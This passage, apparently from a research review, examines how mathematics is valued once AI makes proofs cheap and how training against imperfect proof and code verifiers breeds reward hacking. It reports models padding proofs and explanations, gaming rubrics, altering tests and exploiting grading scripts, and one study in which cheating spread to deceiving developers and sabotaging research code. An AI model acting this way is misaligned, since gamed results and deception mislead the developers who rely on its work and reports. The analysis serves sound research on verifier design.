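Mark Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, agrees that hard theorems no longer automatically settle questions of importance, and thinks mathematicians should respond by deciding openly what they value. For decades they could avoid much of this by judging a lemma by whether it helped with a well-established goal, though somebody still had to choose the goals.

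Braverman considers it part of mathematicians' job to revise their standards for what is valuable, even though outsiders may accuse them of moving the goalposts. Appraisers would likewise lower the price of gold if someone discovered how to make it from other metals. AI can help people explore and evaluate mathematics, but he thinks it can't decide what matters to them, however capable it becomes. He adds that a community can be a credible judge only if many of its members still do mathematics.

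This answers the question of who should decide better than the question of how. Solving a famous problem gave newcomers some protection from established taste, because a committee couldn't easily ignore them. It didn't always work, and Heegner was one exception. But a community that relies more on arguments about importance will probably give more power to people who already have influence.

Qi Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes a more definite rule in *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026). Guo would subtract everything in a paper that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the author did it by hand, and credit indispensable human contributions, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or creating a concept. Guo would apply the same baseline to every paper, because evaluators can't reliably detect AI use from writing style. A clear account of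 failed routes would also earn a little credit.

Guo's rule would reduce the reward for work that machines can do, but evaluators would still have to measure what remained. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted research in information theory, explains why this is difficult. A person's reformulation of a problem may make an AI's lemma possible, and that lemma may then let the person finish the proof. The paper therefore recommends describing what people and AI each did, without assigning each a percentage.

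Guo's baseline also changes as tools improve. An idea that no AI could have produced when its author wrote the paper may be easy for a later model, particularly one trained on that paper. Evaluators would have to test tools from before the idea became public, and even then a prompt could reveal the observation they were trying to credit.

Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, reports an emerging consensus on the editorial boards of several mathematics journals that editors should judge the quality of the mathematics, not how much of it AI produced. Baker agrees but acknowledges that this leaves open how to evaluate scholars. A journal could use Baker's rule while a hiring committee used something closer to Guo's. Publication would then be weaker evidence of the author's ability than it used to be.

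*AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) recommends a less precise alternative, which is to give more weight to choosing worthwhile questions and turning the answers into shared understanding. This would at least reward the clean-up that Math Inc left undone.

### What a proof is worth

These proposals depend on what mathematicians want from a proof. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to be valuable. They call a proof formally correct if somebody could translate it into a formal system like the one Lean uses.

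Correctness isn't sufficient because a correct proof can establish something trivial, or something about objects unconnected to the rest of mathematics. A proof can also show that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why.

Their argument that it isn't necessary is more delicate. They concede that mathematicians could probably formalise any proof they widely accept in some system, so they turn to failed proofs. Gottlob Frege tried to derive mathematics from logic, but as the last volume of his work was about to appear, Bertrand Russell sent him a letter showing that its foundations contained a contradiction. The failure gave a major push to decades of research on the foundations of mathematics. Lev Pontryagin's incorrect calculation about high-dimensional spheres likewise led to the Pontryagin–Thom construction, an important tool in topology.

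A pass-or-fail verifier would have given both men a 0. These examples are enough to show that an incorrect argument can be valuable, though they have the same survivorship bias as the stories about Galois and Kempe. Weatherall and Wolfson also accept that mathematicians ultimately need correct arguments to justify their beliefs. They think the value lies in the whole process of testing and developing ideas, and that a mistake can contribute to it.

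Weatherall and Wolfson argue that even if AI produced readable proofs of interesting theorems, the text would be "essentially sterile" until mathematicians engaged with it. An anonymous reviewer objected that a well-written AI proof of a hard conjecture would surely be worth more than a proof by a lone genius who never shared it. Weatherall and Wolfson agree, because mathematics is a group activity, but they say the AI's proof would matter only through its effect on the group. By that standard, the genius's unshared proof is worthless too, so this part of their argument gives no special reason to discount a machine that writes clearly.

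The argument also fits some uses of mathematics better than others. The computer scientist who commented on Bessis's essay pointed out that people can build on a theorem they know is true without understanding why. András Juhász, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), argues that the goal should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries, and that nobody should preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, objects to treating mathematics as a supply of answers, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out which answers they need.

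### Where the comparison breaks down

Journals and RLVR differ greatly on Weatherall and Wolfson's requirement that a theorem be interesting. Editors of leading journals ask about importance before correctness, while most verifiers don't assess importance. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) makes the same point about formal mathematics, where a checked proof establishes a formal result but its novelty and significance need separate evidence.

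In RLVR, developers make most decisions about importance when they choose the training problems. The model then gets the same reward for solving a trivial problem as for solving a profound one. Proving one of AlphaProof's garbled statements, for example, may be good practice, but it gives the model no direct feedback on which questions are worth asking.

*AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) found that the human texts it sampled emphasized methods, the limits of results and questions for later research more than the AI texts did. One might expect this difference if the models had learned mainly from verdicts on answers. However, a comparison of finished texts can't separate the effect of the reward from differences in instructions or writing conventions.

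Mathematicians can also reach an audience outside journals through seminars, letters and preprints, and a hiring committee can ask a colleague about a strategy that has not worked yet. Bessis never submitted his preprint on Garside categories, but other papers have cited it dozens of times, and its language became part of a 700-page book. In ordinary RLVR, if the verifier rejects an attempt, no other model later picks up a useful definition from it.

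People also do work that no journal rewards. Juhász notes that mathematicians developed large parts of mathematics because they found it beautiful and its questions challenging. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this is effort people would make on a fixed wage, but strong incentives can still crowd it out. The closest equivalent in a language model is the behaviour it learned in earlier training. But mathematicians can protect an interest from career pressure, for example by waiting to pursue it until they have a permanent job, whereas RLVR acts on the model's behaviour from the first update.

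The difference in scale may matter even more. A mathematician who submitted a paper every month for 40 years would receive 480 verdicts. R1-Zero received about 5.3 million during training, 11,000 times as many. The mathematician's papers would also go to different editors and referees, with different tastes and blind spots. If one referee never read past page 20, an author would rarely be able to benefit from that twice. A model faces the same check throughout training, so a flaw that lets one bad attempt through can let through thousands more. This requires no awareness of the flaw, because each update makes attempts like the successful one more likely.

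## What goes wrong when a model is trained against an imperfect verifier

Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs of hard theorems, and 50 of them are right. A grader passes 90% of the right proofs and only 5% of the wrong ones. It accepts 45 right proofs and about 48 wrong ones, so slightly more than half of the proofs it rewards are wrong. If the theorems were easier and 500 of the proofs were right, the same grader would accept 450 right proofs and 25 wrong ones, and only about 5% of the rewards would go to wrong proofs.

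Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, found the same effect in code. They had a 4-billion-parameter model write programs for two sets of problems, then checked the programs with the problems' public tests, which cover only some of the cases a program must handle. The tests caught about 90% of the wrong programs in both sets, but 65% of the programs that passed in the harder set were wrong, compared with 21% in the easier set. These figures imply that only about 6% of all the programs written for the harder set were right, compared with about 25% for the easier set.

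Graders of written proofs are often less accurate than the one in the first example. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave leading models 888 AI-written proofs that experts had marked. GPT-5.5 accepted 79% of the valid proofs and 27% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs and 62% of the invalid ones. The researchers had deliberately kept proofs that were hard to judge, so these models would probably do better on an ordinary batch.

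The grader's accuracy also depends on its prompt. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), a model with a lenient prompt accepted nearly every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. A stricter prompt raised that share to 58%, and the model still accepted 87% of the correct proofs.

### How training finds the errors

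These percentages describe a fixed batch of work, but training changes what the model produces. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, track this change with two quantities: *p*, the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, and *q*, the share of accepted attempts that are wrong, which they call the hacked share. If the verifier never rejects correct work, the share of all attempts that are correct is *p*(1 − *q*). The average reward is *p*, regardless of how much of the accepted work is wrong.

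Suppose that at the start of training the verifier accepts 40% of attempts and 10% of those are wrong. By the end it accepts 70%, and 55% of those are wrong. The reward has risen from 0.40 to 0.70, while the share of right attempts has fallen from 36% to 31.5%. In general, correctness falls as the reward rises whenever

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

The left side is the correctness lost as a larger share of accepted work contains errors, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more work.

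Moya and colleagues identify two influences on the hacked share. First, each update reinforces wrong attempts in proportion to how common they already are among accepted work, so errors that pass tend to become more common. Second, learning to do the task properly has a side effect. For example, a model may learn that successful proofs tend to be long and neatly laid out, and this may help its long, neat, wrong proofs even more than its right ones. The side effect can also favor right attempts, and if it does so strongly enough, the hacked share shrinks.

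A developer can't detect any of this from the training record alone. Suppose the verifier gives the same verdicts in two cases, but every accepted proof is right in the first and some are wrong in the second. The model's attempts, rewards and updates would be the same in both, so no calculation based on the record could distinguish them. The developer needs outside information, such as an expert's audit of some of the accepted proofs. When Moya and colleagues trained a language model with a correction based on such audits, accepted errors became rarer and right answers became more common.

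This impossibility result allows for any pattern of errors. In practice, developers have some idea of what a bad proof looks like and can watch for it.

Some errors also do much more damage than others. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the error rate matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the error. Let *f* be the rate of wrong acceptances and *m* the rate of wrong rejections. If errors strike at random, a right attempt earns more than a wrong one by an average of

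$$J = 1 - f - m.$$

For the grader in the first example, *J* is 0.85, so random errors weaken the signal without reversing it, and they mostly slow learning. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 76% with correct rewards. This is a lenient test, since a related Qwen model improved on the same benchmark with random rewards. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

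Errors that a model can trigger are far more harmful. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, a verifier wrongly accepted any answer that contained a particular word. The trained model reached only 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When another trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it, because the advantage was too small.

Not every imperfect verifier leads to reward hacking. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) used small programs to check proposed counterexamples to specific false statements. One of its authors, who has graduate training in mathematics, checked 101 counterexamples that the programs had accepted, and confirmed 99 of them. The other two showed no sign that the model had learned to exploit the programs. A counterexample is much easier to check than a proof, because a program can often substitute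 it into the statement and calculate.

### A grader that rewarded the look of a proof

*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually candid account of what happened when MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, trained its M2 model with a weak proof grader. M2 wrote proofs for competition problems, and a single language model scored them against a marking scheme. For several hundred training steps, the scores showed no sign of a problem.

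The proofs, however, had grown from about 3,500 characters to 10,000. Most now followed a template with numbered steps and a section headed "Verification", even where this made no mathematical sense. At the hardest point of the argument, the model often wrote something like "it can be shown" and moved on. MiniMax's *MaxProof*, a blog post about the same work, reports that the share of proofs scoring at least 0.7 in training but no more than 0.3 with a separate judge rose from about 2.9% to 8.0%.

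The problem was much worse among proofs with perfect scores. The researchers took 30 of these from steps 200 to 250 and had another judge mark them. It rated 17% correct, 50% partly correct and 33% wrong. The judge's average score was 0.55, compared with 0.99 from the training grader.

That judge was apparently also a language model, and it made mistakes too. The paper's first example is a problem from the 2010 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) about moving coins between six boxes, which asks whether the last box can end up with a specified, enormous number of coins and the others with none. M2 answered yes, but its proof asserted the crucial step without justification. The judge gave it 0.05, partly because it wrongly concluded that the answer was no. It based that conclusion on the claim that a weighted count of the coins always leaves the same remainder when divided by 2011.

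The right answer is yes. The judge's weighted count starts at 63, and a single legal move, replacing one coin in the first box with two in the second, changes it to 66. The proof should still have failed because of the missing step. But the audit is stronger evidence that the training grader was far too lenient than that the exact figure is 17%.

For its next model, M3, MiniMax replaced the grader with a system of four layers:

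- simple rules give a score of 0 to proofs that are empty, repetitive or too long;
- another model strips out stock openings, step headings and verification sections, so that the judges see mainly the mathematics;
- three judges score the proof separately, two with a marking scheme and one by looking for errors without it;
- the reward is the lowest of the three scores.

MiniMax decided that avoiding wrong acceptances mattered more than average accuracy. A wrong rejection usually wastes one attempt among many, but a wrong acceptance gives the model a flawed attempt to imitate.

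M3 scored 27 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO and 26 out of 42 on the 2026 USAMO, the equivalent American contest. MiniMax then added a search procedure, also called MaxProof, in which M3 writes 32 proofs, grades them, and repairs or rewrites the most promising ones for up to ten rounds. This raised the scores to 35 and 36, enough to reach the human gold-medal threshold in both contests. According to MiniMax, some of the largest gains came from telling the grader to separate what is written in a proof from what the grader has derived. Otherwise a capable grader can fill in a gap in the proof without detecting it.

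An expert review confirmed that every submitted proof with full marks was complete and correct, which is good evidence for the whole system. The review doesn't show how much the four layers contributed, because Chen and colleagues report no version of M3 trained with the old grader. The final choice between proofs was also unreliable. On one USAMO problem, the search found a proof worth 6 points out of 7 but submitted one worth 2, because M3 ranked the weaker proof higher for its style.

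### Measuring the damage

MiniMax had no certain way to mark its proofs, so it could only estimate the damage. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate the true score exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the requested tool and the user's role. The model has to explain each decision by citing the features responsible for it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can find every minimal set of features that settles a decision. The true score is high when an explanation cites the features that matter and leaves out the rest.

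The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with the exact score, and then again with several flawed versions of it. Before training, they measured how often each version would rate the worse of two explanations higher. The model's true score started at 0.731.

| Score used in training | How often it prefers the worse explanation | Its own value after training | True score after training |
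|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Are the cited features enough to settle the decision? | 20.8% | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| How many of the necessary features are cited? | 13.2% | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Is the decision itself right? | 50.4% | 1.000 | 0.714 |

In the second and third rows, citing extra features carried no penalty, and the model learned to pad its explanations. One late example cited eight features where three were enough. The last row shows a different failure. Almost every attempt stated the right decision from the beginning, so the rewards in a group were usually all equal, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

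Random errors weakened learning without causing padding, and a language-model judge did no measurable harm. The most damaging flaws gave too much credit for something the model could easily do more of. Arunkumar and colleagues ran the experiment with the second row's score ten more times. The score did harm in every run, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The size of the harm varied too much to predict, and all these results come from small models on one narrow task.

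Developers often grade answers to open-ended questions with a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader checks one by one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader. The weak grader agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong grader agreed on 92% of both. Every 25 training steps, the researchers examined the criteria that the grader had newly credited. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel models rejected it.

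With the weak grader, the share of new credits that were wrong rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The grader usually gave these credits when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied a point without stating it, or only touched on the right topic. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The panel could be wrong too, but a separate medical benchmark showed the same pattern. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader kept improving.

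A better grader could not make up for what the rubric left out. Gupta and Joshi report that, on 78% of prompts, judges who compared answers without a rubric preferred the original model's answer to that of the model trained with the strong grader. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) shows that a fixed verifier's mistakes can do harm even when no model is trained against it. The task was to find a short program that turns given inputs into given outputs. A sound verifier ran each candidate program, while a learned verifier, trained on 1,000 labelled examples, predicted the program's quality from surface features. Each verifier then selected the program it scored highest from a pool of random programs.

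With one program in the pool, the sound verifier's choice and the learned verifier's choice both scored 0.079. With 2,048, the sound verifier's choice scored 0.831. The learned verifier's choices improved until the pool reached about 512 programs and then got worse, falling to 0.104. In a larger version of the task, its choices levelled off instead of getting worse. None of the random programs was designed to fool the verifier. A bigger pool contains more programs that the verifier overrates, and choosing the program with the highest score selects them.

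Reddy and Karmakar also trained a model with GRPO against a fixed learned verifier. The verifier's scores for the model's programs rose while the programs' real performance fell by 90%. When they kept updating the verifier with the true results for a 10% sample, performance stayed about six times as high as with the fixed verifier. This is consistent with Moya and colleagues' argument that training needs some information from outside the verifier.

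### Checking the grader's reasons

A grader can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason, as MiniMax's judge did with the coin problem. In Kong and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs. When its explanation also had to agree with the experts', the figure fell to 55%.

Shao and colleagues tried to prevent this when they trained the grader for DeepSeekMath-V2. If the grader were rewarded only for matching an expert's score, it could invent an error in a bad proof and still get full reward. They added a second grader, called a meta-verifier, to judge whether the errors the first one reports are real and justify its score. The first grader's reward depends on this judgement as well as on matching the expert's score.

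Accurate criticism is especially useful because the proof-writing model uses it to repair its work. A false criticism could lead the model to rewrite a correct step and leave the real gap alone. The meta-verifier is also a language model and can make mistakes, but its task is easier because it only has to check reported errors. Kong and colleagues used a similar model to compare a grader's criticisms with the experts' notes, and its judgments matched those of human assessors 96.7% of the time.

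Xu and colleagues instead train only on rejections. A failed test proves that a program has a bug, but a program can pass a test and still have bugs. Their method makes rejected attempts less likely and never directly rewards accepted ones. It makes larger changes when more attempts in a group passed, and none when every attempt failed.

The 4-billion-parameter model's chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, averaged over five benchmarks, rose from 46.9% to 52.9%, compared with 48.9% under ordinary GRPO. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 44.9% to 52.1%, compared with 48.3% under GRPO. On olympiad mathematics, where the model looked for errors in its own solutions, the two methods gave similar results. One likely reason is that these checks caught only about a tenth of the wrong solutions, leaving little to train on.

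This method would do little for the half-proof from the earlier example. A check that required a final answer would still penalize it if other attempts passed. Only a check that looked for false steps could distinguish an unfinished argument from a wrong one.

### The price of strictness

Kong and colleagues ran their own trained grader eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight passes did. Suppose each pass accepts 90% of right proofs and 5% of wrong ones, and the passes are independent. The chance of accepting a wrong proof is then 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion, while the chance of accepting a right one is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Of the 1,000 proofs in the first example, the grader would accept about 22 right ones and essentially no wrong ones.

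But eight passes by the same model are far from independent. Even different models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Suppose that 1% of the wrong proofs contain a mistake that the grader always misses. All eight passes accept these nine or ten proofs, so nearly a third of the accepted work is still wrong. Training will also reinforce these mistakes most reliably, because they pass every time.

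Correlated errors also mean that strict grading loses fewer correct proofs. If every pass rejected the same 10% of correct proofs, 90% would survive, compared with 43% if the errors were independent. But the lost proofs would all be of the kinds this grader wrongly rejects, and the model would never earn a reward for writing one.

Verifiers seem most likely to reject right answers when the problems are hard. In another study in the survey, a verifier with no reference answers wrongly rejected 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter of the problems, but 49% of those to the hardest quarter. The model also solves hard problems least often, so each wrongly rejected answer matters more.

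Strict grading may also change how a model argues. M3 got full marks on three of the more routine IMO problems by working exhaustively through cases, and Chen and colleagues say its proofs "do not reach the essential structure of the problems". They think the strict reward taught the model to write whatever was easiest to defend. They didn't test this by training a version with a more lenient grader, but it is plausible, because a short proof that depends on an unfamiliar idea gives a grader more to doubt than a long list of routine cases. A journal referee with such doubts could ask the author to explain, but in M3's training the lowest of the three scores was final.

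Kong and colleagues took some steps to keep their grader from being too strict. Most of the proofs their experts had marked were wrong, which could have taught the grader to reject nearly everything, so they added about 1,200 repaired proofs as correct examples. They also use the eight passes to measure models, not to train them, so a wrong rejection lowers a benchmark score but doesn't make a model less likely to write that kind of proof.

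### What a proof assistant leaves open

A proof assistant such as Lean avoids this trade-off between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections because it checks every step. However, it checks the proof only against the formal statement it is given, which may differ from the intended problem.

For example, Lean's natural numbers do not include negative numbers, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement "if *a* − *b* = 0, then *a* = *b*" is true in ordinary arithmetic, but a careless translation into Lean's natural numbers makes it false, so no model can prove it. A translation can also mistakenly include a condition that no number satisfies. The resulting theorem is true only because it applies to no numbers, and Lean will accept a short, valid proof of it.

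Bad translations did little harm in AlphaProof's training, but they matter much more when developers report that a model has solved the original problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that reported 4,833 faults in five benchmarks, 398 of them confirmed by formal proof. Some faults made problems trivially easy, and others made them impossible. A different system translated ordinary answers into Lean and then tried to prove them, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right.

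*ProofGate*, an auditing tool for Lean proofs, separately checks whether the proof is sound, whether the statement matches the original problem, and whether the problem is empty. It inspects the axioms a proof relies on, looks for forbidden commands, tries to refute the statement, and scores how well the statement matches the original wording.

Researchers disagree about whether models will learn to exploit flaws in the checker. One earlier survey, which Gupta and Joshi dispute, argued that RLVR effectively eliminates reward hacking because a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. Reddy and Karmakar likewise write that "a proof checker cannot be flattered". That reasonably describes Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks each step. But other software in the training system supplies the statement, runs the check and records the result, and a flaw in any of it could produce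 an undeserved reward even if the kernel worked perfectly.

The evidence that models exploit such flaws comes mainly from other kinds of task. In one study in the survey, 13 leading models exploited automatic grading scripts at rates between 0% and 22.3%. Fixing the graders reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without making the models less successful. In another study, models could alter the tests that determined their reward, and two of eight learned to do so during training. These results are a good reason to protect the software around Lean, but they don't show how often a model trained on formal proofs would bypass it.

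### When reward hacking spreads

Reward hacking may also affect how a model behaves on tasks unrelated to the faulty reward. In a November 2025 paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Anthropic researchers described giving a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then training it on real programming tasks where cheating was possible. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, including deceiving its developers about its aims and trying to sabotage research code.

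Ordinary safety training on chat-style conversations made the model behave well in conversations but not in some longer tasks where it acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It still cheated, but showed much less of the wider misbehaviour. The researchers think the model had learned to associate cheating with being malicious in general, and that the instructions broke this association. They had chosen tasks that were vulnerable to cheating and told the model about the cheats beforehand, so the experiment shows that learning to cheat can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often it does.

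Studies from 2026 provide evidence of a narrower kind of spread. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their padded-explanation model on 14 real access policies that it hadn't trained on. It padded those explanations too, though the padding didn't show in its overall scores. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, six models first learned from another model's written solutions, only 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. The other four hacked little or not at all. Removing the solutions that passed the tests without solving the problem kept the models from picking up the habit.

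## Giving credit for partial progress

Suppose again that eight attempts at a hard problem all fail, but one proves the right lemma. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from any of the attempts. Developers can give the lemma some credit by rewarding the correct steps before the first mistake, by grading the whole attempt against a list of criteria, or by rewarding each step that raises the estimated chance of success. All three methods require judgements that an answer key can't provide, so they give the model new ways to earn reward without doing useful work.

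### Rewarding the steps before the first mistake

Failed attempts often begin with correct steps. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 wrong attempts from training and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first mistake. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. They also had a model continue from these openings on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. On eight problems where all 32 original attempts had failed, at least one continuation succeeded. The continuations had an advantage, though, because the model got 32 new tries from each opening, or up to 1,024 per problem.

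Their training method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), uses a learned judge to find the first mistake. The model numbers its steps, the judge scores each one, and the first step to score below 0.8 counts as the mistake. In a failed attempt, each token before the mistake has a value of α, which Liu and colleagues set at 0.5, and each later token has a value of 0. In a successful attempt, every token has a value of 1. The advantage of token *t* in attempt *i* is its value minus the group's average:

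$$A_{i,t} = v_{i,t} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\bar{v}_j$$

where *v̄*ⱼ is the average value of the tokens in attempt *j*.

Suppose the lemma takes up the first 40% of the half-proof and the other seven attempts go wrong immediately. The half-proof's average value is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the group's average is 0.2 / 8 = 0.025. The lemma gets an advantage of +0.475 and everything else gets −0.025. If one of the other attempts guesses the right answer, the group's average rises to 0.15, so the guess gets +0.85 and the lemma gets +0.35. GRPO would have given the lemma −0.38 in this second case.

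The lemma does worse as more of the other attempts succeed. If all seven succeed, the group's average is 0.9 and the lemma gets −0.40. For a more capable model, Liu and colleagues recommend a floor of zero on the advantage of correct openings, which prevents the negative value.

In an early version, the model learned to split its reasoning into many small steps. A long step with a mistake near the end earns no reward, but if the model divides it into ten short steps, most of them are correct and earn reward. Liu and colleagues responded by withholding the reward from the last part of the correct opening, and the number of steps fell substantially. They withhold a length equal to that of the problem statement because that length worked best.

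With this correction, VPPO beat GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points in average accuracy over eight benchmarks, depending on the model. With 128 attempts at each AIME problem, its lead was 2.5 to 6.6 points, so VPPO raised average accuracy without solving fewer problems overall. A cruder method, which mixed the judge's average step score into the reward, did worse than GRPO on all three models. Liu and colleagues explain that step scores are noisy and have no clear right value, while the location of the first mistake does.

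They also prove a result about a simplified hard problem, a tree of reasoning *H* steps deep with few correct paths. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a model trained only on final answers needs at least about 2ᴴ/*H* attempts to learn a near-optimal policy, while one trained with VPPO's reward needs at most about *H*. Real judges make mistakes, so the practical advantage is much smaller.

A step can also be correct without being useful. Kempe would have done fairly well under VPPO, because his chains and his sound argument for four neighbours came before his mistake. But an opening that only restated the problem would earn as much per token as his, and an attempt that began with a slip and then found the key idea would earn nothing for that idea.

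### Grading against a rubric

A solution can contain a good lemma and still end in a wrong answer, or reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In an example from *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), a model twice fails to find a pair of functions that satisfy an equation, then writes down the correct pair without deriving it. It checks the case *n* = 1 and declares that the solution holds for every *n*. The researchers call this kind of unexplained jump a miracle step.

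The researchers suspected that the model was remembering answers. When they made it answer without working through the problem, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates in 83% of the miracle-step cases, compared with 63% of the cases where it had reached a right answer by other unsound reasoning. This is suggestive, but they couldn't check what the model had seen in training.

To discourage such jumps, the researchers replaced the pass-or-fail reward with a score from 0 to 10. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each training problem, with criteria such as whether the solution checks its constraints and whether each step follows from earlier ones. The rubrics had to allow any valid method. The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to apply the rubrics, and used its score as the reward. An unfinished attempt can therefore receive partial credit, although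 the score doesn't show which part was good.

The researchers gave the trained models 1,024 attempts at each problem on the 2024 AIME. The model trained on final answers produced at least one right answer with sound reasoning on 26.7% of the problems, and the model trained with rubrics did so on 62.6%. Miracle steps in a sample of solutions fell from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions were longer and included more checks.

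Gemini also judged whether the reasoning was sound, so it might have favoured a model trained on its own rubrics. Human reviewers checked about 860 of its verdicts and agreed with about 88% of them for each model. With 1,024 attempts per problem, even rare wrong acceptances could inflate the results. But the checked sample contained eight wrong acceptances for the model trained on final answers and only one for the model trained with rubrics, so these errors more likely narrowed the gap between the models than created it.

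The method would be hard to use on research problems. The researchers kept only training problems where Gemini's answer matched the answer key, and open problems have no answer key. The grader also stayed fixed during training, so it might undervalue valid methods that the model discovered later. The experiments with weak graders also showed that a model can learn to satisfy a rubric without giving better answers.

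### Rewarding a better chance of success

Developers can also measure how much each step helps. Let *V* be the chance that the model will solve the problem from a given point. To estimate it, developers stop the attempt there, let the model continue several times, and count the successes. The credit for a step is then

$$V(\text{after}) - V(\text{before}).$$

Suppose the half-proof starts with a 2% chance of success, and the lemma raises this to 20%.

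| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proves the lemma | 2% | 20% | +0.18 |
| Tidies the notation | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Makes a fatal substitution | 20% | 0% | −0.20 |

The attempt earns −0.02 in total, but the lemma gets a positive reward and only the substitution gets a negative one.

Extra rewards can easily distract a system from its goal. One system that was learning to ride a bicycle towards a target found that it could collect its bonus repeatedly by riding in a loop. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, apply it to language models:

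$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here *s* and *s′* are the situations before and after a step. The potential Φ can be any function that gives each situation a number, and the discount factor γ is 1 if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding *F* to the original reward does not change which policy, or way of behaving, is best.

The reason is easiest to see when γ is 1. Going from one situation to another and back adds no reward, because the two *F* terms cancel. Over a whole attempt, the *F* terms add up to the final potential minus the starting one. If every attempt ends at the same potential, this total is the same whatever the model does, so it can't make one policy better than another.

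The credits in the table are an example of *F*, with *V* as the potential. They add up to the ordinary reward of 1 or 0, minus the starting 0.02, so they spread that reward over the steps. This can make learning faster, but it can't give the model an incentive for anything the original reward left out.

In the earlier example, the safe route has a 30% chance of success and the deep one has 5%. A model that uses each half the time starts with a 17.5% chance. Choosing the deep route lowers that to 5%, so the choice scores −0.125, however much it would help on later problems. *V* is therefore a narrow kind of research instinct, because it forecasts only whether an approach will work on the problem at hand.

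The estimate is also a forecast of what this particular model can do. A lemma that would let an expert finish the proof earns no credit if the model can't use it. Ai and colleagues reduced the compute needed for the estimates by having the model answer within about 16 tokens, so a lemma that still leaves three pages of work may earn no credit either.

The estimates are also noisy. If the true chance of success is 20%, eight continuations will all fail about 17% of the time, and the lemma will look worthless. Pan and colleagues warn that sampled estimates still take a lot of computation and can be too pessimistic, which can lead a system to drop promising reasoning. They also point to evidence that whether past steps are correct may be unrelated to the chance of future success. For example, a correct step can fail to produce a solution, and a false simplification can happen to lead to the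 right answer.

Ai and colleagues made γ smaller for longer steps, down to 0.9. With γ at 0.9, the lemma earns 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.16, while a step that raises the chance from 80% to 98% earns only 0.082. The model therefore gets more credit for early gains than for late gains of the same size. Varying γ breaks the original guarantee, but they prove that every right solution still earns more than every wrong one if the weight on progress credit is below 0.5, and they used 0.3.

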